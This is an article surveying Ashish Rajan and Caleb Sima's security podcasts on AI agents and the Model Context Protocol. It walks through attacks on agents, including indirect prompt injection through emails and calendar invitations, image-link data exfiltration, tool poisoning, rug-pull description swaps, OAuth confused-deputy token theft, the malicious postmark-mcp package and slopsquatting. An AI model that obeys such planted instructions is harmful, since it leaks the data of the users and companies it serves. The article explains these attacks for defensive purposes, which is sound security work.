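# Ashish Rajan's podcast coverage of AI agent and Model Context Protocol security

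## The two podcasts and their advice before MCP, 2024 to March 2025

Ashish Rajan is a security executive and trainer who hosts two podcasts on how companies protect their computer systems. He presents the *Cloud Security Podcast* and, with Caleb Sima, the *AI Security Podcast*, which was called the AI Cybersecurity Podcast in 2024. Over 2024 and 2025 the AI show increasingly covered AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. In April 2025 it began covering the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic had published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. By then the hosts' advice on agents already centred on identity and access.

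### The hosts, their listeners and the written record

Rajan came to AI from cloud security. QCon London's *Speaker* page for a talk he gave in April 2024 lists him as chief information security officer (CISO) at Kaizenteq. His instructor profile at the security training company SANS, *Ashish Rajan*, lists an earlier post as head of security and compliance at PageUp People and a course on leading cloud security design.

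Sima has spent more of his career building security companies. According to his profile (*Caleb Sima*) at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, he co-founded SPI Dynamics and Bluebox, which HP and Lookout respectively later bought, and then ran security at the online brokerage Robinhood. He also advises and invests in security startups, so he has a financial interest in the market the show discusses. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) appointed him chair of its AI Safety Initiative in July of that year.

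The *AI Security Podcast* is for CISOs, security architects and engineers. They mostly buy or connect AI systems that somebody else trained, so the advice is about what a company can configure, restrict or monitor. The *Cloud Security Podcast* has a wider scope and, by its own count, more than 150,000 people tuning in. The description in its spring 2024 listing covered only the public cloud, while its 2026 description also includes cloud security "for AI systems".

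The written record of these episodes consists mostly of show notes, which contain a summary of a paragraph or two, a list of chapter headings with times, and some links. The notes identify the guest and show which subjects came up, in what order and for roughly how long, but they seldom show which speaker made a point, and they leave out most of the reasoning. They are also partly advertising. For example, the notes to an April 2024 interview with a SentinelOne executive end with a link to the company's product. They are sometimes inaccurate too. The *AI Security Podcast* notes of 18 April 2025 expanded MCP correctly, but the notes to a conference recap three weeks later expanded it as "Multi-Cloud Platform". Whoever wrote that line was probably not following the conversation closely, so the wording of a summary is weak evidence for what Rajan or Sima thinks.

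### An assistant that reads email and updates a calendar

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to go through the morning's email and put any meetings in the calendar. The language model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so a surrounding program sends it the request along with the names and descriptions of tools, which are functions that can read the inbox, create an event or send a message. The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs to use. The program runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as text, and the model picks the next step. The steps depend on what the emails contain, whereas an ordinary script would take the same steps in the same order every morning.

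This dependence makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an outsider sends the employee an email with an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the email as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates orders from material to summarise. Security researchers call the attack indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, as it does here.

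If the assistant can only write summaries, a successful injection produces a bad summary. That may mislead the employee, but no invoice leaves the company unless the employee acts. If the assistant can also send mail, the same injected sentence makes it send the invoices without anyone else acting.

A plain chatbot can leak data too. The *AI Security Podcast* notes for an April 2025 interview with Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, list "markdown image exfiltration" among the flaws that companies miss. In that attack, the model writes an image link with private data in the web address, and the chat window sends the data out when it loads the image. A developer can prevent this by changing how the window displays images. An agent's ability to send mail is harder to remove, because it may be the reason the employee wanted the agent.

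In an episode of 29 April 2026, Elie Bursztein, a research scientist and co-author of Google's Secure AI Framework, described a documented attack similar to this example. A malicious Google Calendar invitation caused an agent to execute unauthorised commands without the victim clicking on anything. The notes contrast older AI, a passive "brain in a jar", with an agent that acts on a person's behalf.

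The email assistant's requests to the mail server go through two ordinary checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what it may do. Neither check stops the invoices from being sent, because the request comes from the company's own assistant with a valid key, and that key covers sending mail.

A narrower key would have stopped them. Least privilege is the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task requires, and this task requires only reading the inbox and adding events to one calendar. With a key limited to that, the attacker can still plant a false meeting, perhaps with a harmful link in its description, but cannot make the assistant email the invoices out. The assistant must also be unable to invite outside guests, because the text of an invitation could carry the same information.

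The key makes the assistant a non-human identity, the industry's term for an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies had many of these before agents arrived. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Non-Human Identities in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) puts the ratio at 45 non-human identities for every human one. A guest on Forcepoint's *Securing AI Agents Non Human Identity*, a security vendor's podcast, gives almost the same example as above, saying that an agent that reads email, adds a calendar invitation or sends a Slack message uses the same identities and keys that server software used before it.

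However, the old methods of managing such keys only partly carry over to agents. A backup program makes the same calls every night, and an administrator can work out from its code what access it needs. Vakulov (2026) points out in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* that agents behave less predictably and often inherit broad access. The administrator therefore has to set limits without knowing in advance which calls an agent will make.

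### From testing models to managing access, 2024

In early 2024, agents were not yet the main subject on either show. Two spring episodes of the Cloud Security Podcast covered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with guests Michael Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, and Joseph Katsioloudes of its Security Lab. Copilot then mainly suggested code, which had no effect unless a developer accepted it.

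The AI show began with the security of the model itself. Its guest on 4 April 2024 was Rob Ragan of the security testing firm Bishop Fox, and one of the questions was how to threat model a large language model. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, who could attack it, how they could do so, and which controls would stop them. The chapter on threat modelling takes up about four minutes of the 53-minute episode. The episode notes link to garak and PyRIT, two open-source tools that send hostile prompts to a model and record its responses.

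Such tools are useful for testing whether a model will follow a planted instruction. They cannot show how much damage would result, because that depends on what the model is connected to. A threat model for the email assistant would have to cover the mailbox, the calendar, the key and everyone who can email the employee.

Access came up more directly over the summer. In June 2024 the *AI Security Podcast* published a live recording from the BSidesSF conference in which Rajan, Sima and the security researcher Clint Gibler discussed whether companies can trust AI to manage permissions. The recap of the Black Hat conference, published on 6 September, has a chapter on "LLM Firewalls and Access Management". An LLM firewall filters the text going into or out of a language model.

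A filter has to detect an attack to stop it, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack indefinitely. Access controls limit what the model can do after reading the attack, so they do not depend on detecting it. The chapter lasts about three minutes, and the notes do not record which approach the hosts preferred.

On 4 November 2024 the hosts published a panel with Jason Clinton, CISO of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, CISO of Google DeepMind, and Kristy Hornland, a cybersecurity director at the consultancy KPMG. One chapter is titled "AI's talking to other AI's", and the summary links communication between models to trust and safety. Suppose, for example, that the email assistant arranges a meeting by exchanging messages with another company's assistant. Each assistant reads text that an outside system wrote, and neither company controls the other's model, permissions or logs.

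This is also a third-party risk, one a company takes on through its suppliers and partners. Judging by the chapter marks, the panel spent about thirteen of the 76 minutes on third-party risk and fewer than five on AIs talking to each other. That seems to match what CISOs were dealing with in 2024, when staff were already using outside AI services but few companies had agents negotiating with other agents. Another chapter covers CISOs' wish to see how their companies use AI.

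Thacker discussed the attack itself again in an episode on 22 November with Daniel Miessler, a security researcher who writes under the name Unsupervised Learning. They spent nine minutes on the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection. As security researchers commonly use the terms, a user jailbreaks a model by talking it out of its developer's rules, whereas prompt injection subverts an application's instructions and can come from a third party, with an innocent user as the victim. The employee with the email assistant needs protection from prompt injection. The notes also cover attacks through images, audio and video, which a filter for written text alone would miss.

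### The security plan of January 2025

Agents became central to the coverage in January 2025. On 26 January the *AI Security Podcast* published a 38-minute conversation between its two hosts on what a company's AI security plan for 2025 should contain. The episode summary presents agentic AI, meaning agents that perform tasks autonomously, as the development to plan for. It describes the plan in terms of identity and access management (IAM), the systems and procedures a company uses to create accounts, check who is using them and decide what each may do. It refers to a "resurgence" of IAM and an "urgent need" for least privilege. One chapter, about seven minutes long, is titled "IAM's fire comeback".

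"Comeback" is an apt word, because IAM is old and unglamorous work. Companies have long given employees too much access, and the practice persists partly because people rarely use all of it. An employee who can read every folder on a shared drive will open only a few. An agent with the same access may search them all in a minute if that looks like a way to finish its task, or if it follows a planted instruction. Excess access that did little harm with employees therefore becomes dangerous with agents, which is probably the best argument for starting an agent security plan with permissions.

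The notes also mention monitoring and incident response, and for the email assistant both come down to identity again. Suppose the assistant has its own key and the mail server logs every use of it. An investigator can then see which messages the assistant opened and what it did afterwards, and can cancel the key without locking the employee out. If the assistant works through the employee's own login, the log may not distinguish the two, and cancelling the login stops the employee's work as well. (Whether an agent should borrow a person's permissions or have its own became a main subject of the 2026 episodes.)

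A chapter of under two minutes covers "Different Levels of Agentic AI", but the episode notes don't define the levels. The last fifteen minutes, the longest stretch of the episode, cover the top three things for an AI cybersecurity plan, but the notes don't list them. The summary emphasizes IAM, least privilege and monitoring, but it would be a guess to say these were the three.

Applying the advice requires dividing assistants into levels of autonomy, whatever levels the hosts used. An assistant that proposes a calendar entry, one that creates the entry after the employee approves it, and one that creates it without approval may all use the same model. The first needs no permission to change the calendar. The second does, but the employee sees each change first, a protection that weakens once they get used to clicking yes. With the third, protection depends mostly on the limits placed on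 its key.

Least privilege becomes harder to apply as an agent becomes more useful. It is easy to apply to an assistant with one narrow job, but when an employee wants help with "whatever comes up", nobody can specify the agent's task beforehand, so a rule that allows only what the task requires gives little guidance. Least privilege also does not protect against misuse of access that the agent does need, such as the false meeting in the calendar.

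### Miessler on agents and non-human identities

It also matters whether a product is actually an agent. An interview with the detection engineer Dylan Williams on 7 February 2025 has a chapter on the difference between agentic AI and automation, and Miessler's episode of 28 February, *The Truth Behind AI Agents*, discusses the question at length. According to the *AI Security Podcast* summary, most companies that call their tools AI agents are misleading their customers. The notes list this as a topic of the conversation and do not explicitly attribute the claim to Miessler.

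The complaint about marketing matters to security teams. Suppose a vendor sells a "calendar agent" that only searches emails for dates and fills in a form. Its steps are fixed, so the team can treat it like any other script, giving it a fixed list of permissions and setting an alarm for anything outside the list. If a model chooses the steps, normal behaviour varies from day to day, and such an alarm is much harder to set. A buyer therefore needs to know what the model decides and which tools it can call, and can't learn either from the label "agent".

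Miessler's episode runs to 79 minutes. About fifteen of them cover how agents affect attackers and defenders, and another eight cover agents and non-human identities. This discussion is closely related to the January plan. Companies usually protect logins with passwords, codes sent to phones, and managers who report when somebody has left, all of which assume that the user is a person. An agent cannot answer a phone, so it typically holds a key that works for anyone who has it. No manager reports that the agent's project has ended, so a forgotten key may keep working for years. IAM for agents therefore has to give each key at least a named owner and an expiry date.

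On 20 March 2025 the hosts spoke with Adrian Ludwig, CISO of Tools for Humanity, about how people can prove they are human when AI can imitate faces and voices. His company's product for this, World ID, uses biometrics and blockchain. Such proof would help an employee who receives a suspicious call, but it would not solve the email assistant's problem, which comes from a sentence somebody else wrote even though the employee and the assistant are both genuine.

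None of the notes from November 2024 to March 2025 mentions MCP, although Anthropic had published it before the January plan. The name first appears on 5 April 2025, in a chapter heading for the interview with Thacker.

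## How MCP works and the risks the hosts raised, April and May 2025

The interview with Joseph Thacker on 5 April 2025 included just under three minutes on MCP security. The hosts of the *AI Security Podcast* returned to the protocol three times over the next six weeks. They compared it with a newer protocol from Google on 18 April, discussed it in their recap of the RSA security conference on 9 May, and raised it on 16 May with Leonard Tang, chief executive of the AI testing company Haize Labs. The notes to these episodes mention risks such as remote execution and weak authentication but barely explain them. Following one request through the protocol helps show where those risks arise.

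### How an assistant opens a Jira ticket

Jira is a product that companies use to track tasks and faults. Suppose an employee tells an assistant to open a ticket for the broken printer on the third floor. Without a shared protocol, the assistant's developer has to write code specially for Jira, and then more code for every other product. With MCP, somebody writes one MCP server for Jira, a program that offers Jira's functions as tools, and any application with an MCP client can use it. The client is the part of the application that connects to a server. According to the architecture overview on the Model Context Protocol site, an application creates a separate client for each server. The ticket request then goes through these steps:

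1. The client requests the Jira server's list of tools. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each one. A tool for creating tickets might take a project, a title and a description of the fault.
2. The application combines this list with the lists from any other connected servers and gives it to the model along with the employee's sentence.
3. The model returns the name of the ticket tool and the inputs to use.
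4. The application routes the call to the Jira client, which sends it to the Jira server.
5. The server makes a matching request to Jira, using a credential that Jira accepts. Jira checks the credential, creates the ticket and returns its number.
6. The server sends the number back as text. The application adds it to the conversation, and the model tells the employee that the ticket is open.

The model receives the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the result, but it does not need the server's Jira credential. If the credential is kept from the model, the model cannot leak it but can still misuse it, because any call the model makes uses the server's access to Jira.

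If the server runs on another company's computers, the client normally holds a token for the MCP server, and the server holds a different token for Jira. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to Jira. One reason, given in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that Jira may log the request under a different identity from that of the MCP server that sent it, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

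### Servers on laptops and servers on the network

An MCP server can also run on the employee's laptop. The application starts it like any other program and exchanges messages with it inside the machine. A local server usually has one client, while a remote server usually has many. A local server also gets the Jira credential from a different place, typically a settings file or environment variables passed to it at startup.

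Local servers seem to be the more common kind. Bryan Woolgar-O'Neil, a co-founder of Harmonic Security, told Rajan in a later interview, *Is Developer Friendly AI Security Possible with MCP & Shadow AI*, that 70% of MCP servers run on developers' laptops. The episode summary gives no basis for the figure.

Installing a local server means running somebody else's code. An attacker can hide a malicious program in the server or put a harmful command in the configuration that starts it. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that the attacker can then run any command with the application's privileges. The attacker could copy the laptop's private keys or delete its files. This attack does not involve the model, and using a Jira key with narrow permissions does not limit the damage, because it happens on the laptop.

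Connecting to a remote server does not by itself let it run code on the user's laptop, but the server's operator sees every input the client sends, controls every description and result it returns to the model, and may hold Jira tokens for hundreds of employees. The operator can also rewrite a tool's description at any time, as Christian Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different*, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update.

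A remote server can attack the application that connects to it. During login, the server supplies a web address for the application to open. If the application opens it through a command shell, an attacker can put shell commands in the address and run code on the user's laptop, even though the server is remote. So the safety of connecting to a remote server depends partly on how carefully the application's developer wrote the code that opens the address.

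An attacker who controls the application gains more than one who controls a single server. The application holds the tokens for every server it uses, has access to the whole conversation and can call tools that nobody requested. A compromised Jira server directly exposes Jira and, if it runs locally, the laptop. It can also send text that misdirects the model's use of other tools. But if one remote server handles Jira for the whole company, that server is a more valuable target than the application.

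The guidance describes an attack in which the attacker uses their own malicious client, without breaking into the employee's application. It works against a remote server that uses one fixed identity with Jira's login service for all its users. The employee logs in normally, and the login service stores a cookie in the browser recording that the employee approved that identity. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the login service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The MCP server then sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that lets them act in Jira as the employee.

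Here the MCP server is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access for someone who lacks it. To prevent the attack, the server has to get the employee's approval for each new client before contacting Jira's login service.

### What the hosts and their guests discussed

The main episode is AI CyberSecurity Podcast's *MCP vs A2A Explained* (2025). Its summary describes MCP as giving AI "hands and feet" to use desktops, browsers and company tools such as Jira. The chapter on MCP's security risks takes up about four and a half of the episode's 54 minutes and covers remote execution and authentication. The summary also mentions the need for robust authorization and privilege management.

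Remote execution usually means that an outsider runs commands on a victim's machine. Both a malicious local server and the attack through the login address fit that description, but the notes do not record which the hosts had in mind. The other concerns are clearer in the Jira example, where the server has to know which employee and which application are calling it, and whether that employee may open tickets in that project. Privilege management matters because whoever set up the server may have given it an administrator's key. The server could then delete projects, even though the employee only wanted to report a printer problem.

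The hosts also spent a three-minute chapter on "MCP firewalls" and "AI DNS". MCP firewalls are likely to emerge, according to the summary. They would sit between client and server and allow only some calls. For example, a firewall might let the assistant create tickets but never delete them. DNS translates internet names into addresses, so an AI version would presumably help agents find services, though the notes do not define it.

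That prediction has held up fairly well. The July 2026 version of the protocol requires remote requests to name the tool in a header, so a gateway between client and server can allow or refuse a call without reading its full contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Messages between an application and a local server still bypass a gateway on the company network because they never leave the laptop, which is a large gap if Woolgar-O'Neil's 70% is roughly right.

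By the RSA recap three weeks later, the hosts had moved from explaining MCP to discussing how to deploy it. According to the notes, MCPs "are exploding", and the question is how a company can deploy them safely without slowing the business down. Three consecutive chapters, eleven minutes in total, cover deployment dangers, practical steps for CISOs, and the difference between server and client risk. The chapter on AI and access management alone runs for nearly twelve minutes, which is consistent with the emphasis on identity in the hosts' January plan.

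The notes do not list the practical steps, but the distinction between servers and clients suggests where a CISO would start. A company can restrict which local servers employees install and give each server a key with limited permissions. Neither measure protects the tokens in a badly written application, so the company has to approve the application separately.

Tang's interview has a seven-minute chapter titled "MCP for AI: Enterprise Ready or Still Too Early?" The notes do not include his answer. The next chapter covers mitigation with precise classifiers, which are models that filter inputs and outputs. Even a very good filter would not address the risk of an administrator's key on a laptop, so it would not have made MCP ready for enterprises.

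### MCP's authorization rules since March 2025

"Too early" was a reasonable judgment in May 2025. The protocol's revision of 26 March had added an authorization framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025), only seven weeks before Tang's episode came out. The framework uses OAuth 2.1, a version of a widely used standard for giving applications limited access. The user logs in at a trusted service and approves the application, which receives a token and never sees the password.

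The March specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made authorization optional. It recommended the OAuth framework for remote servers, while local servers were supposed to take credentials from their environment. A developer could therefore publish a remote Jira server with no login and still comply with the specification. The hosts' concern about authentication was justified, and it applied to the protocol as well as to careless users.

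The June 2025 revision dealt with malicious servers more directly. In the March version's worked example, the MCP server issued its own tokens. Under the June changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the server checks tokens and has a standard way to direct clients to the service that issues them, which can be a login system the company already runs.

Clients also had to state which server a token was for, so that a server could reject tokens meant for another. Suppose an employee connects to a malicious note-taking server that relies on the same login service as the company's Jira server. If the token the employee sends to the note-taking server doesn't name a destination, the attacker might be able to use it at the Jira server too.

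This protection works only if the login service supports it and the Jira server performs its check. Both the client's statement and the server's check were still "widely omitted" in September 2026, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. The June revision also introduced the security guidance quoted above, so CISOs listening in April and May did not yet have it.

In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way to request permissions, which OAuth calls scopes, gradually. The assistant can start with a scope for reading tickets and request one for creating them when the employee first needs it. This is a practical form of least privilege, but it depends on the server's author. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), if a server does not specify the scopes for a request, the client should request every scope on the server's published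 list, which produces a token with broad permissions if the list is long.

The revision of 28 July 2026 closed some narrower gaps. In one attack it addresses, an assistant uses two login services, one of them controlled by an attacker. The attacker tries to get the client to send them a login code that the legitimate service issued. If the response names a login service, clients must now check that it is the one they meant to use. The revision also deprecates the method clients use to register themselves automatically, which the attacker in the cookie example used (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Login services can keep supporting it for now, and the project has promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

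Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 version. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), by the security vendor Tigera, lists agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit as things the specification still leaves to companies. In the Jira example, a valid token shows that the employee approved the assistant's access. The server still has to check whether this deletion is acceptable, and the company has to record which agent requested it.

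Schneider goes further and argues that an MCP server cannot identify which user made a request. That is a fair description of a server that many people use through one shared key, but it is too strong for a remote server that uses OAuth properly, because the token can identify the employee. None of these revisions protects against prompt injection, since the resulting call carries a valid token, as the email assistant's did.

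### A2A and the contest between the protocols

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025, before the hosts' episode that month. A speaker in an O'Reilly interview compares A2A agents to employees with business cards. Each agent publishes a card describing its skills, and a client uses the cards to choose an agent for a task.

With A2A, the employee's assistant could hand the whole printer problem to an IT support agent, which might look up the warranty, contact the supplier and open a Jira ticket through MCP. In the earlier example, the assistant chose one operation, creating a ticket, which a company can write a permission for. Writing one for "get the printer working" is much harder, because the support agent chooses the operations and the company may not know them in advance.

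The hosts debated whether MCP and A2A complement each other or compete in the episode's longest chapter, at more than twelve minutes. The protocols' purposes look complementary. Auth0's *MCP vs A2A* takes that position, as does Forrester's *MCP Doesn't Stand For "Many Critical Problems"*, which places MCP within an agent and A2A between agents and warns that both create new vulnerabilities. Auth0 sells identity software and gains if companies adopt either protocol. The protocols do compete for a company's limited time and money, since it may find that MCP alone covers what it needs.

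A company might put off A2A because of concerns about reliability. In an SE Radio interview, Amey Desai of the data company Nexla doubted that A2A was reliable enough for production, because failures compound when a task passes through several agents. If five agents must all succeed and each independently does so 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 77% of the time. Long chains of agents have this problem under any protocol, but A2A is meant for building such chains.

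By September 2025, enterprises had adopted MCP faster than A2A. David Gildea of the data protection company Druva discussed why, despite MCP's weaker security features, in AI Adoption Playbook's *Building deterministic security for multi-agent AI workflows* (2025). Dev Rishi, general manager of AI at Rubrik, another data protection company, discussed the two protocols with Rajan and Sima on the *AI Security Podcast* on 23 January 2026. The episode's last chapter is titled "Why A2A is Technically Superior but MCP Might Win". The title probably reflects Rishi's view, though the notes do not attribute it or explain how A2A is superior.

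Figures published since then support the second half of that title. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in the directory for the Claude assistant. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and these figures include no comparable count for A2A. But a fourfold rise in about seven months is hard to explain without a real increase in use.

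Anthropic no longer develops MCP alone. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, now hosts the protocol, and the foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes the July revision as making it easier to run and extend. Shared governance lowers the risk that one supplier will change the protocol to suit itself, but it does not guarantee that the servers people build with MCP are trustworthy.

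Rajan and Sima were more sceptical of MCP by the spring of 2026, at least as a selling point. Their episode of 18 March, on what CISOs should ask AI security vendors, has a four-minute chapter called "The Myth of MCP (Model Context Protocol) as the Gold Standard". It follows a chapter naming API access, which lets other programs use a product directly, as the most important thing to ask a vendor about. The order suggests that the hosts thought an MCP server was no substitute for a good API, though the episode notes do not confirm this. An MCP server offers only the functions its author chose to turn into tools, and a security team that automates its own work may need other functions too.

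Neither host had given up on the protocol. In an episode published five weeks earlier, Sima said that Pepper, the AI agent he built to manage his email and meetings, writes its own MCP servers when it needs new tools. An agent like that makes it harder for a CISO to approve servers before employees install them, because a server may not exist until the agent needs it.

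## Threat modelling, malicious servers and prompt injection, June to December 2025

On 31 July 2025 the *AI Security Podcast* released an episode on how to threat model AI systems. Rajan had recorded the conversation that spring at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, and the *Cloud Security Podcast* (2025) had first released it on 27 May as *Securing AI*. Conference Intel's *BSidesSF 2025*, a set of machine-written summaries of the conference's talks, lists his guests as Jackie Bow, who leads threat detection engineering at Anthropic, and Kane Narraway, who leads enterprise security at the design software company Canva.

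Bow spoke mainly about using AI for defence. Her team had built an investigation tool called Clue in about three months with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Narraway spoke about how a company secures the AI products it brings in. He argued that many of their risks are amplified versions of risks that companies already had with software as a service, which a supplier runs and customers use over the internet. He ranked access, integrations and authorization highest. For example, excess access to files is an old problem that becomes more dangerous once an agent can search them all.

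Later work mostly supports Narraway. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) sorts threats into new ones and traditional ones that AI and MCP amplify. In October 2025, Rajan and Sima reached a similar view of attackers after reading Anthropic's threat intelligence report. According to the episode summary, AI was making existing attacks easier and more professional, but not necessarily creating new ones. The word "many" in Narraway's claim still matters, because the older software did not follow instructions it found in a document.

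### A threat model for AI search

Narraway gave his own talk at the conference on 26 April, about AI search products such as Glean and Guru. These gather a company's documents, chats and tickets from sources such as its shared drive, chat system and Jira, and answer questions about them in one place. The talk's abstract, *One Search To Rule Them All* (BSidesSF, 2025), compares them to Google for "juicy, sensitive corporate information".

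Besides the documents, the assets include the credentials the product uses to read every connected system and, usually, an index that is in effect a second copy of all their text. Stealing the index therefore exposes much more than stealing a login to a single system such as Jira. The thief gets the salary spreadsheet, the merger plan and every password an engineer has pasted into a chat.

An attacker can use the search box as an entry point, either with a stolen login or by working at the company. Content is another entry point. The product reads whatever people write in the connected systems, so anyone who can post in a public channel can feed text to the model. The connectors and the administrator's console are also worth attacking.

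The simplest attack path involves no hacking. Years ago, somebody in human resources accidentally shared the salary spreadsheet with the whole company. The mistake did no harm because nobody knew where the file was. Now an employee asks the search tool what the directors earn. The tool finds the spreadsheet on the drive, confirms that the employee has permission to open it, and answers.

Gupta (2026) explains in *How does Glean keep sensitive data secure while still using AI?* that Glean enforces the source system's permissions, so users see only what they could already open there. That protects a company only if the source permissions are right. Canva's rollout of Glean seems to have exposed authorization faults, including one in which restoring content in Atlassian's software wiped its permissions, according to the machine-written summary of Narraway's *One Search To Rule Them All* (2025).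 Presumably a restricted page that somebody deleted and restored became open to everyone, and Glean, working as designed, then made it easy to find.

In August 2024, the newsletter of Clint Gibler, an earlier guest of Rajan and Sima, covered Narraway's written threat model of AI search and an attack on Slack's AI assistant (tl;dr sec's *Cloud Security Slides, Threat Modeling, Security Program Templates*). The security company PromptArmor had shown that an attacker could post an instruction in a public channel and wait for a colleague to ask the assistant about a key stored in a private one. The assistant then displayed a link with the key hidden in its address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. The attacker didn't need access to the private channel because the assistant used the colleague's access.

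The two paths need different controls. To protect the spreadsheet, the company can search for words like "salary" from an ordinary employee's account before launch, correct the permissions on whatever turns up, and leave human resources and legal files unconnected until that is done. To block the planted message, it needs the product to stop displaying links to outside sites. Neither control works on the other path, so a team that bought controls before working out the paths could easily cover only one.

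Narraway also saw the same patterns in MCP as in AI search. An application with MCP servers for the drive, the chat system and Jira can read roughly as much as the search product. It may also be able to make changes, so the threat model has to cover harmful actions as well as leaks.

### Venables, Hasse and deterministic access control

In the *AI Security Podcast* episode of 6 June, Phil Venables, the former CISO of Google Cloud, divided the problem by type of control into software lifecycle risk, data governance and operational risk management. For the search product, these might cover how the supplier builds and updates it, which sources it may index, and what the company does when it fails. Most large companies already have somebody responsible for each area, so a CISO could assign the work quickly. But someone using only these categories would probably miss the Slack attack, which exploits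 the indexed content, the way the product displays links and the fact that nobody is monitoring either.

Damian Hasse, CISO of Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for companies, starts with the individual feature. In the 22 August episode, he described assessing the specific use case and the data involved, then building several layers of defence against threats such as prompt injection and data leakage. This is closer to Narraway's method. A post on the threat modelling blog Shostack + Friends criticises most AI risk guidance for being unclear about its scenario, or for setting tasks nobody can complete, such as estimating the likelihood of an attacker's next move. Hasse's method at least starts with a scenario, but somebody has to understand it, and he warned that the committees companies set up to approve AI projects may lack members who know machine learning.

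Hasse's interview ends with two minutes on "Why Access Control in AI is a Deterministic Problem". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model often doesn't, and a small change in wording can change its answer. If the search product gives the model every document and instructs it to reveal salaries only to human resources, a model that follows the instruction 99.9% of the time still leaks salaries about ten times in 10,000 requests.

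Alternatively, ordinary code can look up the employee's permissions first and give the model only the documents the employee may open. The model can't reveal a salary it never received, whatever anyone types. This design is also faster, since a permission lookup usually takes far less time than having another model read each prompt. Hasse's interview also has a chapter on performance as the biggest challenge in real-time AI security.

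Deterministic checks have limits too. If restoring a page wipes its permissions, the code will show that page to the wrong people every time. The checks also cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it needs.

### What a company trusts when it installs an MCP server

These methods assume that the connecting software is trustworthy. A company that installs a third-party MCP server trusts its author, anyone else who can publish under the author's name, the developers of its dependencies, and all their future updates. In *MCP Can Be RCE for You and Me*, Mogull (2025), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, warns of remote code execution but calls himself a "huge fan" of MCP and thinks companies have good reason to use it.

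In tool poisoning, a malicious server's author attacks through the model by hiding instructions in a tool's description. The model receives every tool's description, including any hidden instructions, even if it never calls that tool. For example, the description of a currency converter might contain instructions to fetch a private file and include its contents in the next request, while the employee may see only the name "currency converter".

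Reading a tool's description before approving it helps only until the description changes. Christian Schneider describes an attack called a rug pull, in which the server offers a harmless description, waits for the user's approval and then substitutes a malicious one. He cites 2025 research by Elastic Security Labs that found most MCP clients do not ask for approval again after such a change.

The first malicious MCP server that researchers reported finding in public use was an altered copy of one made by Postmark, a service that sends email for other software. A developer copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025,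 contained one extra line. It made the developer a hidden recipient of every email, so the attack did not need to deceive a model.

Limiting the server's key would not have helped, because the server needed permission to send email. Nor would an approval screen, if the server added the extra recipient after the employee approved the email. The model's request and the confirmation it received both looked normal. However, the copies were visible in the mail logs, where the same unfamiliar address appeared on every message.

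Koi's estimates of the damage are much weaker than its account of the code. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) puts the total at about 1,643 downloads and dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If those dates are right, teams could not have trusted the tool for months, as Koi claimed. Koi also sells protection against such packages. However, the theft is well established, and OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version and the method.

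The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept working. Postmark advised users to check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Checking the publisher would have exposed this impostor. Two months later, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed three versions of another MCP server package as malicious. These were published under the name of Postman, a company that makes API testing tools, so checking the publisher would not have been enough. The record links them to a wave of attacks on prominent npm packages. Installing only a reviewed version and waiting before accepting updates is a better defence against both cases. OSV published its postmark-mcp record nine days after the malicious release, so a two-week delay would have been enough. But the delay also holds back security fixes, so a company would need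 a way to let urgent ones through.

### Invented package names and the Proximity scanner

A developer can also install a malicious package because a model suggested it. Guy Podjarny, founder of the software companies Snyk and Tessl, discussed this risk, called "slopsquatting", on the *AI Security Podcast* on 12 June. Language models that write code sometimes refer to packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns an invented name can register it and wait for somebody to install the package.

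The episode summary suggests that this may be a greater risk than typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of real names. That is plausible because people make different typing errors, while one model may suggest the same invented name to many people. If a coding agent installs packages without asking, the developer also has no chance to notice an unfamiliar name first.

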